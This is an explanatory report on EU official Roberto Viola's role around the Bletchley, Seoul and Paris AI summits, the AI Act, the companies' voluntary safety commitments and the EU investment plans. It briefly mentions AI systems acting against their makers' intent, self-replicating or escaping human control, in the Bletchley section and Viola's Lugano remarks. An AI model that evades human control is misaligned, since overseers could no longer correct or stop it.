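# Roberto Viola and the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris AI summits

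## Viola's post and who represented the EU at the three summits

Between November 2023 and February 2025, governments met at three international summits on artificial intelligence, at Bletchley Park in England, in Seoul and in Paris. During that period, the European Union finished the AI Act, its binding law on AI, and began to apply it. Roberto Viola ran the department responsible for that law throughout. He is Director-General of DG CONNECT, the digital policy department of the European Commission, the EU's executive arm.

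Viola is an Italian engineer. According to the European Commission's *Roberto Viola* (2025), an official biography, he worked at the European Space Agency from 1985 to 1999, where his posts included head of telecommunication and broadcasting satellite services. He then joined AGCOM, Italy's media and telecoms regulator, and was its secretary general from 2005 to 2012. He moved to DG CONNECT in 2012 as deputy. CCIA (2015), a trade association for the computer and communications industry, welcomed his promotion to Director-General, which took effect on 1 September 2015. He still held the post on 1 October 2026, when *Tlc*, by the news agency Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor, quoted him on fibre networks. The Commission biography lists a degree in electronic engineering and an MBA, while Armangau's 2024 interview, *Euronews Digital Summer*, gives him a doctorate, perhaps because the Italian title *dottore*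 comes with an ordinary degree.

### What a Director-General does

A commissioner is a politician and a Director-General is a civil servant. The Commission has 27 members, one from each EU country, who together form the College. According to the Commission's account of its structure, they carry political responsibility and the Commission answers to the European Parliament, while the Directors-General manage the administration under them. The European Commission's *Working Methods* (2019) states that the College delegates "operational implementation" to the Directors-General. Each Director-General reports to a commissioner but owes loyalty to the College as a whole. Between the second and third summits, Viola's commissioner changed from Thierry Breton, who held the portfolio until September 2024, to Henna Virkkunen, who took it over that December.

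Article 51 of the Commission's Rules of Procedure (European Commission, 2024) requires Directors-General to advise their commissioners and to develop, as well as implement, the policies entrusted to them. They also allocate staff and money within their departments, spend their share of the EU budget, and certify each year that the spending was legal and regular. The Commission adopted these rules in December 2024, so of the three summits they cover only Paris, but the 2019 working methods already divided responsibilities between the College and the administration in the same way.

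Google, Amazon and other technology companies wrote to Virkkunen around the time she took office, and the Commission tried to withhold the letters. The Irish Times (2026) called this unusual for such standard correspondence. Viola, "the top civil servant in the commissioner's department", argued that the letters should not be released because they contained information about the companies' positions.

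Speaking for the Commission abroad is more constrained. The President represents the institution. Officials can also present its position, but under Article 54 of the same rules their department must first get the agreement of the Legal Service, the Secretariat-General (the President's coordinating department) and any other department concerned. Several departments will therefore have cleared any position that Viola presents to a foreign government.

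Viola sometimes speaks for more than the Commission. In July 2026 he delivered a statement "on behalf of the European Union and its Member States" at a United Nations meeting in Geneva, and the EU's diplomatic service published it as EEAS's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). That statement is the EU's agreed position. His answers in an interview such as Armangau's are his own and commit nobody else, but they are good evidence of how the head of the department sees a question, and they probably stay close to Commission policy.

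### The AI Act

The AI Act, which Viola's department is responsible for, sorts AI systems by the risk they pose. It bans a few practices outright, including social scoring and certain kinds of harmful manipulation. Providers may sell high-risk systems, such as software that employers use to sift job applicants, only if the systems meet requirements on matters like data quality, documentation and human oversight. A lighter tier of systems faces transparency rules, under which people talking to a chatbot must be able to know that it is a machine. Most other uses, such as spam filters, carry few or no new obligations. General-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and include large language models, are subject to separate duties.

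The AI Office, which is part of DG CONNECT, supervises those general-purpose models. Its director in 2024 was Lucilla Sioli, whose duties covered both the implementation of the AI Act and international collaboration on AI, according to a speaker's profile in the OECD's *2024 GPAI Summit Serbia*. The office also has a role in summit diplomacy. Several governments set up AI safety institutes in this period to test advanced models and study their risks, and the EU suggested that the AI Office would do that job for the EU, as the Washington think tank CSIS reported in *The AI Seoul Summit*. Part of Viola's department therefore enforced a binding law and was also the EU's counterpart to these institutes, most of which had no such law to enforce.

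The Act was at a different stage at each summit. The Commission had proposed it in April 2021, after a white paper in February 2020, according to Daily Sabah's coverage of the Seoul meeting. When the Bletchley summit opened in November 2023, the European Parliament and the Council, which brings together the member states' governments, were still negotiating. They reached a political deal that December, and the Council gave its final approval on 21 May 2024, the day of the leaders' session in Seoul. The law entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its first provisions, including the bans, applied from 2 February 2025, eight days before the Paris summit began.

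### Bletchley Park, Seoul and Paris

The United Kingdom convened the first summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023 to find next steps for safely developing frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The participating countries agreed the Bletchley Declaration on the first day. According to the UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the declaration recognised a consensus on AI's opportunities and risks and the need to act together on frontier AI safety.

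Commission President Ursula von der Leyen was the EU's lead representative at Bletchley. She met the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, on the morning of 2 November, and he welcomed the EU's support for the Declaration, according to the UK Government's *PM meeting with European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen* (2023). In a speech prepared for a session that day on safety priorities for 2024 and beyond, she hoped that over the next five years "we learn from the past, and act fast" (von der Leyen, *Remarks of President von der Leyen at the Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit*, 2023). Věra Jourová, a Commission vice-president, also attended.

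South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted the follow-up summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. CSIS noted that attendance and press coverage were down, as expected for an event billed as a "mini summit". The summit produced more documents than Bletchley, however. On 21 May the leaders of ten countries and the EU issued the Seoul Declaration, which presents safety, innovation and inclusivity as interrelated goals (AI Seoul Summit, 2024). An annex covered cooperation on the science of AI safety. Ministers issued their own statement the next day, and 16 companies made voluntary safety commitments.

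Who acted for the EU in Seoul is harder to establish, because the published documents give titles and institutions rather than names. A notice from the Italian prime minister's office, published with the text of *President Meloni's video message to the AI Seoul Summit* (Meloni, 2024), lists "the Vice President of the European Commission" among the participants in the leaders' session, which was held online. The Commission had several vice-presidents at the time, so the title does not identify the person. It does rule out Viola as the EU's representative in that session, since vice-presidents are commissioners and Viola was not one.

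A senior Commission official could more plausibly have represented the EU at the ministers' sessions on 22 May, though whether one did is unknown. The signatories of the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) are the ministers of 27 countries "and the representative of the European Union", who need not have been a commissioner. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024) lists the European Commission as a participant, also without naming its representative. The same account shows that governments did not always send their most senior politicians, since Japan's participant was a parliamentary vice-minister, who used the occasion to meet a German state secretary.

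The record is much fuller for Paris, where France hosted the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025 with India as co-chair. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) set out the summit's main document, a non-binding text, for the member states in advance. Their governments had to approve the endorsement before the summit. The Council's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that all of them approved it in a written vote that closed on the evening of 6 February. Neither DG CONNECT nor even the College could therefore decide alone to back the Paris statement.

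Three members of the College were due to attend the Paris summit: von der Leyen, Virkkunen and Stéphane Séjourné, the executive vice-president for industrial strategy. The European Commission's press release of 7 February, *President von der Leyen and Executive Vice-Presidents Virkkunen and Séjourné attend...* (2025), gives their programme, and Agence Europe's *Paris welcomes Heads of State and European Commissioners for AI Summit* (2025) names the same three. All three were to join a meeting at the Élysée Palace with heads of state and government and company chiefs. Virkkunen was also to speak at two sessions that the AI Office coordinated: a panel on AI governance, with an update on the code of practice that the EU was drafting for general-purpose models, and a workshop on European AI companies and computing centres.

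The press release and the Agence Europe item are both announcements from before the event, but there is later evidence for von der Leyen. The text of her address, *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* (von der Leyen, 2025), is dated 11 February. That same day, the digital policy group Open Future reported in *The Paris AI Action Summit* (2025) on the €200 billion investment target she had announced at the summit.

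### Where Viola was

None of the sources consulted names Viola as a participant at Bletchley Park, in Seoul or in Paris, but this does not prove he was absent. The British notice from Bletchley concerns one conversation between two leaders. The documents from the ministers' sessions in Seoul name nobody from the EU, so the omission of his name is hardly evidence that he was absent. The Commission's press release for Paris sets out the programme of three politicians, and such notices often leave out the officials who travel with them.

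Viola's name does appear in records when he has a formal role. It is in the Geneva statement and on the OECD's *Roberto Viola*, a participants' page for a 2024 ministerial meeting, where he is listed under "EU". This makes it somewhat less likely that he took a leading public part in Paris, where the EU's speakers are well documented, but it has no bearing on whether he attended as an adviser.

His department was involved in the Paris summit. Besides the AI Office's two sessions, the Digital Europe Programme, an EU funding programme in DG CONNECT's field, helped to organise the summit, according to the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*. Viola could plausibly have gone as head of the department or left the trip to Sioli, whose job included international collaboration, but both are guesses.

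One dated record of Viola close to a summit is a listing that names him as a speaker at the Festival dell'Economia di Trento, an economics festival in northern Italy. The festival ran from 23 to 26 May 2024, starting the day after the Seoul ministers' sessions. The listing does not give the day he spoke, so he could have flown back from Seoul in time for the later days. He could also have followed the leaders' session of 21 May from anywhere, because it took place online.

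The Commission's transparency rules could help a little in establishing whether Viola attended a summit. Directors-General must publish their policy meetings with organisations and self-employed individuals, and the Commission decision that created this duty requires each entry to give the date, place, organisation and subject. In December 2024 the Commission extended the practice to other staff in management posts. An entry showing that Viola met a company in Paris on 10 February 2025 would place him in the city during the summit. The lack of an entry would not show whether he attended, because an official who only sits in on a summit session has no such meeting to declare.

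## Bletchley Park and Seoul: the AI Act beside voluntary safety commitments

The 28 countries and the EU that agreed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023 described the dangers of frontier AI in specific terms but were vague about who had to do what. The UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) warns that people might deliberately misuse the most capable models, or that there might be "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning models that act against their makers' wishes. The governments worried most about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, and saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

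Everything was voluntary for companies. The governments affirmed that developers of unusually powerful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing, and encouraged them to be open about how they would measure and contain harmful capabilities. CSIS later described this as a call on developers to submit their models for safety testing, but the wording is weaker than that. It does not specify who would do the testing, a deadline, or a level of risk at which a company should stop.

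The governments made only slightly firmer commitments. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, to develop "respective risk-based policies" and to meet again in 2024. They also accepted that their approaches might differ with "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". That clause allowed governments with no plans for a binding law to sign alongside the EU, which was still finishing one.

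Von der Leyen used her Bletchley speech to set out the Commission's line, a framework with four parts:

1. An independent scientific community, with public funding and access to supercomputers, to evaluate AI systems.
2. Internationally accepted procedures and standards for testing safety.
3. A standard practice of reporting and following up every significant incident, as in aviation.
4. An international system of alerts, fed by trusted flaggers.

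She then went further than the Declaration, arguing that public authorities needed binding rules and powers of intervention "as a complement and backstop to self regulation". She said a European AI Office could oversee the most advanced models, enforce the rules in all member states and cooperate with the new British and American safety institutes. Viola's department later housed that office, but the speech is evidence of the Commission's position, not of his own opinion.

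### A stalled law and a lecture in Lugano

A week after she spoke, the talks on the AI Act stalled over this question as it applied to foundation models, the term then used for general-purpose models. Kohn and van Neerven (2023), in *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?*, describe a meeting on 9 November at which member states objected to any regulation of these models. The European Parliament's representatives reportedly walked out two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss. Germany, France and Italy, which had just agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, were under pressure from companies such as Aleph Alpha and Mistral and wanted the developers to regulate themselves under a code of conduct.

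The Commission offered a compromise on 19 November. It kept stricter duties for the most powerful models, which would at first be identified by computing power. It also added codes of practice to help companies comply, but did not mention sanctions. DG CONNECT was responsible for the law, so its officials probably drafted the compromise. The sources consulted do not record what Viola himself contributed.

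On 18 December 2023, nine days after the negotiators reached their deal, Viola gave a public lecture in Lugano on regulating AI, where a Swiss foundation was awarding him a prize. This was between the Bletchley and Seoul summits. The foundation's account, Fondazione Möbius' *Come regolamentare l’intelligenza artificiale (IA) a beneficio della società* (2023), is an Italian summary, not a transcript, so his exact wording is uncertain.

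When his host asked him to judge what the United States, China and Britain had done, Viola put the Americans ahead. He said the White House had got AI companies to sign a code, which was very different from laissez-faire. The account has one sentence on Britain, that some scientists had created a monitoring group, which is probably a reference to the new AI safety institute. The account does not mention the summit Britain had hosted the month before. Viola's list of dangers was still close to the Declaration's. It included malware and help with making biological weapons, and he later said AI might learn to replicate itself and escape human control.

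In January 2024 Viola spoke at DLD Munich, an annual technology conference, and DLD (2024) published a video of the talk, "Regulation vs. Innovation in AI". DLD's speaker profile, which wrongly calls him a commissioner, describes the subject as Europe's way of regulating AI while still encouraging innovation, but gives too little detail to show what he argued.

### What the companies promised in Seoul

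At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a list of things they said they would do. The Bletchley summit had produced no such list. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Mistral from France, Samsung from South Korea and Zhipu.ai from China. By 7 February 2025, the UK Government had added more organisations to the list of signatories.

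The text reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) commits a company to assess a model's risks before releasing it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The company sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without safeguards, and monitors how close the model is to them. It explains how it will keep risks below the thresholds, including how it will protect the weights of unreleased models. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model.) It decides in advance what to do if a model reaches a threshold, and commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard can bring the risk back below the threshold.

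Each company had to publish a safety framework covering all this before the summit in France. The company could leave out details that would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information, but it should share more with trusted bodies such as its home government.

The promise not to build a model is strong, but each company sets its own thresholds, though governments may give advice on them. A company may also change its approach if it publishes its reasons. The law firm Freshfields, in *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024), noted the criticism that the commitments were voluntary, but thought the participation of both Chinese and American companies particularly significant. A European law could not easily have secured the participation of companies that do not sell in Europe.

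The frameworks that followed were weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve developers' frameworks and found commitments so vague that outsiders could hardly tell whether a company had kept them. A company that matched the best of its peers on every point would have scored 54%, compared with a median of about 18%. The scores depend on the assessors' criteria, but this gap suggests that many companies could have promised more.

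### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act applies its rules for systemic risk to a general-purpose model if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps). Siméon Campos, whose organisation SaferAI rates companies' safety frameworks, said in a talk on the Code of Practice that this is about the scale of OpenAI's GPT-4 or greater (Campos, 2025, *The EU Code of Practice*).

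Systemic risk is also broader than the severe risks discussed in Seoul. Recital 110 of the Act, as quoted in the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), covers major accidents and serious consequences for public health, as well as harm to democratic processes and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content.

The provider of such a model must evaluate it, assess and mitigate the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. The Code of Practice turns these duties into procedures. A provider that follows the Code must always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. According to Campos, it also has to estimate the remaining risk, at least as a range, and withhold the model if that risk is unacceptable. Its security must be good enough to stop anyone short of a state,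 including its own employees, from stealing the model. It gives the AI Office a report on each model by the time of release.

Much of this is familiar from Seoul. Campos treats the Code's "safety and security framework" as the same kind of document that companies already publish under other names. Unlike those documents, the Code's framework goes to a regulator.

### One model under both sets of rules

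Suppose an American company that has signed the Seoul commitments trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, three times the AI Act's threshold, and plans to sell it in the EU. Tests suggest the model could help an amateur produce a dangerous pathogen.

Under the Seoul commitments, the company consults its own framework. If such help counts as intolerable under that framework, the company must add safeguards, test again and release the model only if it judges the remaining risk below its threshold. The company sets the threshold and decides whether the model has passed. If it releases the model anyway, critics can point to the broken promise and its home government can complain, but nobody has the power under the commitments to stop or fine it.

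Under the AI Act, the amount of computation used to train a model determines whether the duties apply, whatever the company thinks of the model. The company has to evaluate the model and reduce the risk, and if it has signed the Code, it reports the results to the AI Office. If it releases the model without adequate safeguards, the Commission can run its own evaluation, restrict the model's access to the European market and fine the company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine is therefore €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, and €15 million for one with a turnover of €200 million, since 3% of that would be only €6 million.

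If the company keeps the model out of the EU, the Act's duties generally don't apply and only the Seoul promises remain. However, the Seoul text covers models that match or exceed the most advanced ones available, so it will stop covering a model of this size as more advanced models are released, while the model will stay above the Act's fixed threshold.

### Viola's remarks in 2024

Viola gave a talk at the EU's delegation in London three weeks before the Seoul summit. Aspen Institute UK's invitation, *The EU’s Approach to AI* (2024), dates it to 30 April. The delegation's notice, EEAS's *The EU’s approach to artificial intelligence centres on excellence and trust*, places the talk weeks before the Act's official publication but does not quote him. Neither text mentions the summits.

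The next morning the regulatory news service MLex reported remarks by Viola that probably come from this talk, though its report does not name the occasion (Hersey, 2024, *EU's AI office taking shape but it faces challenges*). He said that applications were flooding in and that the AI Office should grow over time to 150 people and be "quite an office". He also warned that developers might in future be less willing to share their models with regulators anywhere in the world. That would be a problem for the AI Office, which was about to supervise such models, and equally for the safety institutes, most of which depended on the companies' cooperation. Euronews reported that the Commission announced the creation of the office on 29 May, a week after Seoul.

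In September 2024 Armangau asked Viola what more the EU needed to do on AI. Besides discussing investment, he said, "I don't think additional AI regulation is needed." He described the AI Act as comprehensive and said the priority "for the time being" should be to enforce it together with the EU's other digital laws. When she asked whether some global harmonisation of enforcement mattered, he called it crucial, especially a shared understanding with allies of how to govern AI. He said the EU already worked closely with the American safety institute and wanted to form "a coalition of like-minded countries" with the British, Japanese, Korean and Canadian institutes.

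Plans for that coalition already existed. The annex to the Seoul Declaration, printed in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), is a statement of intent to build an international network for the science of AI safety, with exchanges of evaluations, data sets and information about models. The declaration itself supports safety institutes and "other relevant institutions including supervisory bodies", a phrase that fits the AI Office well. The network first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, and the AI Office took part, according to the European Commission's *Fostering global AI safety* (2024).

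One could therefore read Viola as treating the summits as a complement to the law, with Brussels supplying the binding rules and the summits the international cooperation. The September interview gives this reading some support, because the five countries he named are the five that CSIS listed after Seoul as having or having announced a safety institute. He was in effect describing the network that the summit had endorsed. The EU statement he delivered in Geneva in July 2026 similarly presents the EU's risk-based law first and then offers that experience to the rest of the world, though it gives the EU's agreed position and not necessarily his own.

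But he did not mention the summits in the interview, and cited only one international text, the G7's principles on AI. In Lugano he had also expressed a different hope, that the AI Act would become a world standard as the EU's data protection law had. On that view, international meetings are useful mainly because they spread European rules. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that Viola saw cooperation between safety institutes as a complement to enforcing the Act. We can only infer that he saw the summits themselves the same way.

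The sources consulted contain no direct comment by Viola on the Seoul company commitments. The closest is his remark about the White House code in Lugano, five months before Seoul, which suggests that he regarded a voluntary code as a real intervention. He also said there that companies producing in Europe must follow European rules and that protests against this made no sense, so he evidently did not think a code could replace the law.

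### Would binding rules drive developers away, or date too quickly?

Jonas Andrulis, the founder of Aleph Alpha, argued against binding rules at the same DLD conference where Viola spoke. According to The Innovator (2024), he said it was a mistake to regulate foundation models at all because young European companies would spend their time on compliance instead of innovation. Opposition continued into the summer of 2025, when the Swedish prime minister, the head of Bosch and the trade association CCIA Europe were among those calling for a delay to the rules for general-purpose models, according to TNW's *‘Europe is not the US’* (2025).

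Viola had replied before either of these. In April 2021 he and Lucilla Sioli argued in *Here lies the true strength of our AI Regulation*, published by an Italian technology site, that the rules would build trust and so increase demand, and that a start-up which followed them would gain an advantage abroad. In Lugano he relied on the size of the market. A local newspaper, laRegione, paraphrased him as saying that a multinational can threaten to leave one country, but when the whole EU acts it lobbies as hard as it can and then adapts (*Intelligenza artificiale all’europea*, 2023). He conceded that European regulation was also a burden, and that Europe might need a compromise between solid rules and a sustainable economy.

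The argument from market size has held up fairly well. By August 2025, according to Campos, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI had signed the Code of Practice. Meta had not, though it had signed the voluntary commitments in Seoul. Campos said Meta had added a notice to a model's download page that roughly told users not to deploy the model in the EU. A large market gives companies more reason to sell there than to open their models to inspection, which was the problem Viola had raised in London.

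Viola has given two different answers on whether the rules would become outdated. In 2021, he and Sioli compared the law to a slow-release medicine, with general principles that detailed standards would fill in later, and wrote that it would not easily become outdated. Part of it did so almost at once. Kohn and van Neerven point out that the Commission's original proposal had no provisions on general-purpose models, and the legislators had to add them.

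When someone in the Lugano audience asked whether AI would outgrow fixed rules, Viola agreed that it would certainly be able to get past them. He compared the problem to cybersecurity and trusted a vigilant scientific community and a commission of experts to catch whatever came up. This is more realistic than the 2021 answer, but it makes the law's effectiveness depend on its supervisors, and his confidence that they would catch everything is hard to justify.

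The legislators' solution was to leave the details to a document that is easier to revise. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, explained in February 2026 that the Act deals with frontier AI through a code of practice instead of detailed legal requirements, according to Digital Watch's *How the EU’s GPAI Code Shapes Safe and Trustworthy AI Governance* (2026). The computing threshold is more rigid. By August 2025, experts who had chaired the drafting of the Code were suggesting raising it tenfold, to 10²⁶ operations, which would leave the AI Office with far fewer models to supervise.

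### The binding route since 2025

Nine independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting of the Code, which took ten months and four drafts. Campos, who had researched such frameworks, called the result a major success. He guessed that companies would have to meet about three quarters of its commitments by mid-2026, and expected the AI Office to increase pressure gradually before it fined anyone. Signing is optional, but a company that declines, as Meta did, must still comply with the Act and find another way to show that it does.

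The duties applied from 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them by evaluating general-purpose models, restricting their access to the market and fining their providers, as The Next Web (August 2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*.

In August 2025 Campos thought Meta could be fined within a year to eighteen months if it kept resisting. But he thought the AI Office would prefer to avoid a fine, and that such a case would probably end up in court.

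## Paris: the turn to investment

Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit in 2023, and France hosted the AI Action Summit in February 2025. According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, "action" mostly meant adopting AI. The change in emphasis had begun in Seoul, where the leaders put innovation and inclusivity alongside safety, but Paris went much further. Torchio's *The Paris Summit* (2025) lists five themes in the programme: public-interest AI, jobs, culture and innovation, trust (which presumably included safety), and global AI governance.

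The summit was also much bigger. Britain had capped attendance at 100 people from about 30 countries, while France hosted more than 1,000 from over 100 countries. That made agreement harder but helped President Emmanuel Macron attract money. The day before the summit opened, he announced €109 billion of private investment in AI infrastructure in France. Von der Leyen said in her speech that past summits had laid the groundwork for AI safety but "this Summit is focused on action".

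### The refusals to sign

By CSIS's count, 61 countries and regional blocs, including China, signed the summit's statement. They agreed to launch a platform and incubator for public-interest AI, do more about AI's environmental impact, and set up a network of observatories to study AI's effect on jobs. These promises are modest, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign.

Their reasons were very different. A British spokesperson told the Financial Times that the text "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough on national security. The Americans reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateralism, inclusivity, diversity and the environment. According to Torchio, they also objected to references to existential risk and to a role for the United Nations. Wording that satisfied both would have been hard to find, since more detail on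 global governance would probably have added to the American objections.

The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned in his speech on 11 February that hasty legislation could kill AI, and urged Europeans to approach it with optimism instead of regulation. Agence Europe's *At AI Summit in Paris, J.D. Vance warns EU against excessive regulation* called the speech "highly biased". The European laws that CSIS reports him attacking by name were the General Data Protection Regulation, which covers personal data, and the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, not the AI Act. He said the Digital Services Act forced American companies into censorship. Viola's department enforces that law too, and five months earlier Viola had told Armangau that he was recruiting more staff for it.

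Von der Leyen spoke immediately after Vance, who did not stay to listen.

### What the €200 billion consists of

Von der Leyen announced that the EU aimed to mobilise €200 billion for AI. She said in her speech that companies and investors in a private scheme, the European AI Champions Initiative, had pledged €150 billion of this, and that InvestAI, the Commission's initiative, would "top up" that sum by €50 billion. Torchio gives €58 billion of public funds instead of the speech's €50 billion.

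In the speech, the name InvestAI refers to the €50 billion, but the European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025), a news article from the same day, uses it for the whole €200 billion. The article also announces a €20 billion fund for AI gigafactories, very large computing centres for training the most complex models. Neither document states outright which part of the total contains this fund. Open Future placed it inside the €50 billion, which is almost certainly right because the other €150 billion came from a separate private pledge. Neither document itemises what the remaining €30 billion is for.

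Even the €20 billion was to be only partly public money, so the public contribution was much smaller than the headline figure. The Commission planned a layered fund, in which shares carry different levels of risk, with the EU budget reducing the risk for other investors. The EU's initial share would come from existing programmes such as Horizon Europe, which funds research, rather than from new money. Member states could add money from their regional development funds.

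The fund was meant to pay for four gigafactories, each with about 100,000 advanced chips. That was roughly four times as many as in the AI factories, the smaller EU-backed computing centres then under construction. The EU and its member states had already committed €10 billion to the AI factories. Von der Leyen compared the gigafactories to CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, because companies and researchers from many countries would share equipment that few of them could afford alone.

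### Did Paris sideline safety?

Many people who had welcomed Bletchley were disappointed by Paris. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity", and the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group concerned with extreme risks, urged countries not to sign the statement. Torchio pointed out that the statement contained no substantial commitments on safety, even though the first full International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence led by Yoshua Bengio, had come out just before the summit. Many of the companies that signed the Seoul commitments had published their safety frameworks on time, but according to CSIS none of them presented one in Paris, preferring to show new products.

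The critics are right about the official texts and the leaders' speeches. Some of the roughly 100 side events did address a safety concern, the loss of human control over frontier AI, but governments did not have to commit to anything there. A few days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

The Commission answered that investment and trust go together. Von der Leyen presented the AI Act as a single set of safety rules for 450 million people in place of 27 national ones, and argued that "safety is in the interest of business". She also promised to cut red tape. The European Commission's *Executive Vice-President Virkkunen participates in AI Action Summit* (2025) likewise described the purpose of her visit as "trustworthy AI and innovation".

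This is a good answer to anyone who thought the EU had given up on regulation, but it is less convincing on the severe risks discussed at Bletchley. A hospital may well refuse to buy diagnostic software it does not trust, so safety rules can help to sell that software. However, the hospital has little reason to ask whether the underlying model could help someone else make a pathogen. Customers' trust alone therefore gives a developer little reason to deal with that risk, which is why the Act's separate duties for the most capable models matter. Those duties would also cover any such model that a company trained in a gigafactory and sold in the EU.

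### Viola on investment before Paris

Viola was asking for much of this before the summit. When Armangau asked him in September 2024 what more Europe should do on AI, he began with investment in "top-tier computing infrastructure to develop cutting-edge algorithms". He wanted start-ups, researchers and established industries to work together around that infrastructure, in an ecosystem he called AI factories. He also thought it vital that smaller companies adopt AI. He said in the same answer that no further AI regulation was needed.

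Viola mentioned private capital only when the conversation turned to quantum computing, which uses quantum physics to tackle some problems that ordinary computers cannot handle. He said Europe was excellent at public investment in the field but was "lagging in attracting private capital", especially compared with the United States, and that public money alone would not be enough. InvestAI rested on the same reasoning, since it used public money to draw in private investors. He also said that the digital industrial revolution "hasn't clicked yet" in Europe, where new companies had trouble growing beyond the start-up stage.

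Viola was explaining a policy that his department was already carrying out, not a personal programme. The Commission had launched the AI factories in January 2024, eight months before the interview, as part of a package on AI innovation.

### Standards and simplification

None of the sources consulted quotes Viola in Paris or in the weeks around the summit. The closest remarks they report are from London, about five weeks later. Hersey (2025), in *EU AI project will 'fall apart' without standards, Viola says* (17 March), reports him as saying that industry consultation could lead to the simplification of some aspects of the AI Act, and that the EU's AI plans would fall apart without standards. He also praised organisations and member states for taking part in linking up their AI projects.

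The warning about standards follows from how the Act works. According to Carnegie Endowment (2024), the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are deliberately open-ended, and providers have to judge how much risk their systems pose and how to address it. Technical standards fill in the detail. For example, a company that makes software for sifting job applications has to control the quality of its training data, and a standard can set out which checks to run and how to record them.

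A harmonised standard is one that European standards bodies write to support an EU law and that the Commission then recognises. If a company follows the standard, the authorities presume that it meets the corresponding requirement of the Act, which is known as a presumption of conformity. A company can still comply without one, but Adam Leon Smith explains in his newsletter that it then has to prove its compliance in another way, which is more complex and expensive. Small companies would find this hardest.

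CEN and CENELEC, the two bodies responsible for the standards, had planned to finish them by August 2025 but moved the date to 2026. *Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, describes a study in which the German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute interviewed 23 AI providers, including Mistral, and concluded that the timetable was unrealistic for most organisations. More than 1,000 experts were taking part at national level, according to a presentation by Hallensleben (2026) in *Standards as a pathway to AI Act compliance and beyond*. The public consultations on most of the drafts were due to run until May 2026, three months before the date then set for the high-risk rules. The presentation has a question mark after the date for those rules.

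These standards mainly concern high-risk systems. The Code of Practice serves a similar purpose for general-purpose models, so Viola's warning in London probably had little to do with the frontier models discussed at the summits.

### Viola's later remarks

On 2 October 2025 Viola spoke at Connact Media, an event in the European Parliament about the news and cultural industries. He said that "rules are not enough" and that public and private bodies must work together "because investments are needed". These quotes come from an English translation in Eunews' *Media and AI, Viola (DG Connect): "Rules are not enough"* (2025), so his exact words may have been different. He was talking about the media, and feared that AI agents would damage professional journalism and that Europe would underestimate the threat, as it had with the first wave of the web.

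His remedy went beyond newspapers. He wanted Europe to "play the game and not just be the referee", which meant training European AI and investing in gigafactories. In the short term, he also wanted to move forward with applying the AI Act, and he worried that some countries would adopt their own national laws.

In July 2026, Viola delivered a statement in Geneva on behalf of the EU and its member states, not in a personal capacity. EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026) records that he delivered it at the United Nations' first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with representatives of more than 170 countries.

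In the statement, the EU promises to upgrade Europe's public supercomputers into AI factories and gigafactories, expand computing capacity, and promote the use of AI throughout industry. The risks it lists are, first, harm to children, then attacks on power grids, energy and water use, financial instability, and the loss of income for artists and journalists. The EU warns against "a race to the bottom" in which developers pursue technological advances whatever the consequences, and supports an independent UN scientific panel that would give governments a shared body of evidence. It links investment to risk by arguing that there will be no innovation without adoption "and no adoption without trust in the technology".

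Von der Leyen had made the same argument in Paris. The text EEAS published gives recent developments in frontier AI as a reason to share information quickly, but does not mention biological weapons or loss of control, both of which Viola had raised in his 2023 Lugano lecture. This omission cannot show that he had stopped worrying about them, because 27 governments backed the text.

### Did Paris change his emphasis?

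Viola supported investment in AI before the Paris summit. He had asked for computing infrastructure five months earlier, and the AI factories were older still. In 2021 he and Sioli had already linked regulation to growth, arguing that rules would create trust and so increase demand. His statements on the AI Act could still be read as a change of mind, since in 2024 he wanted to enforce it, and in 2025, after Paris, he was open to simplifying it and told an audience that rules were not enough.

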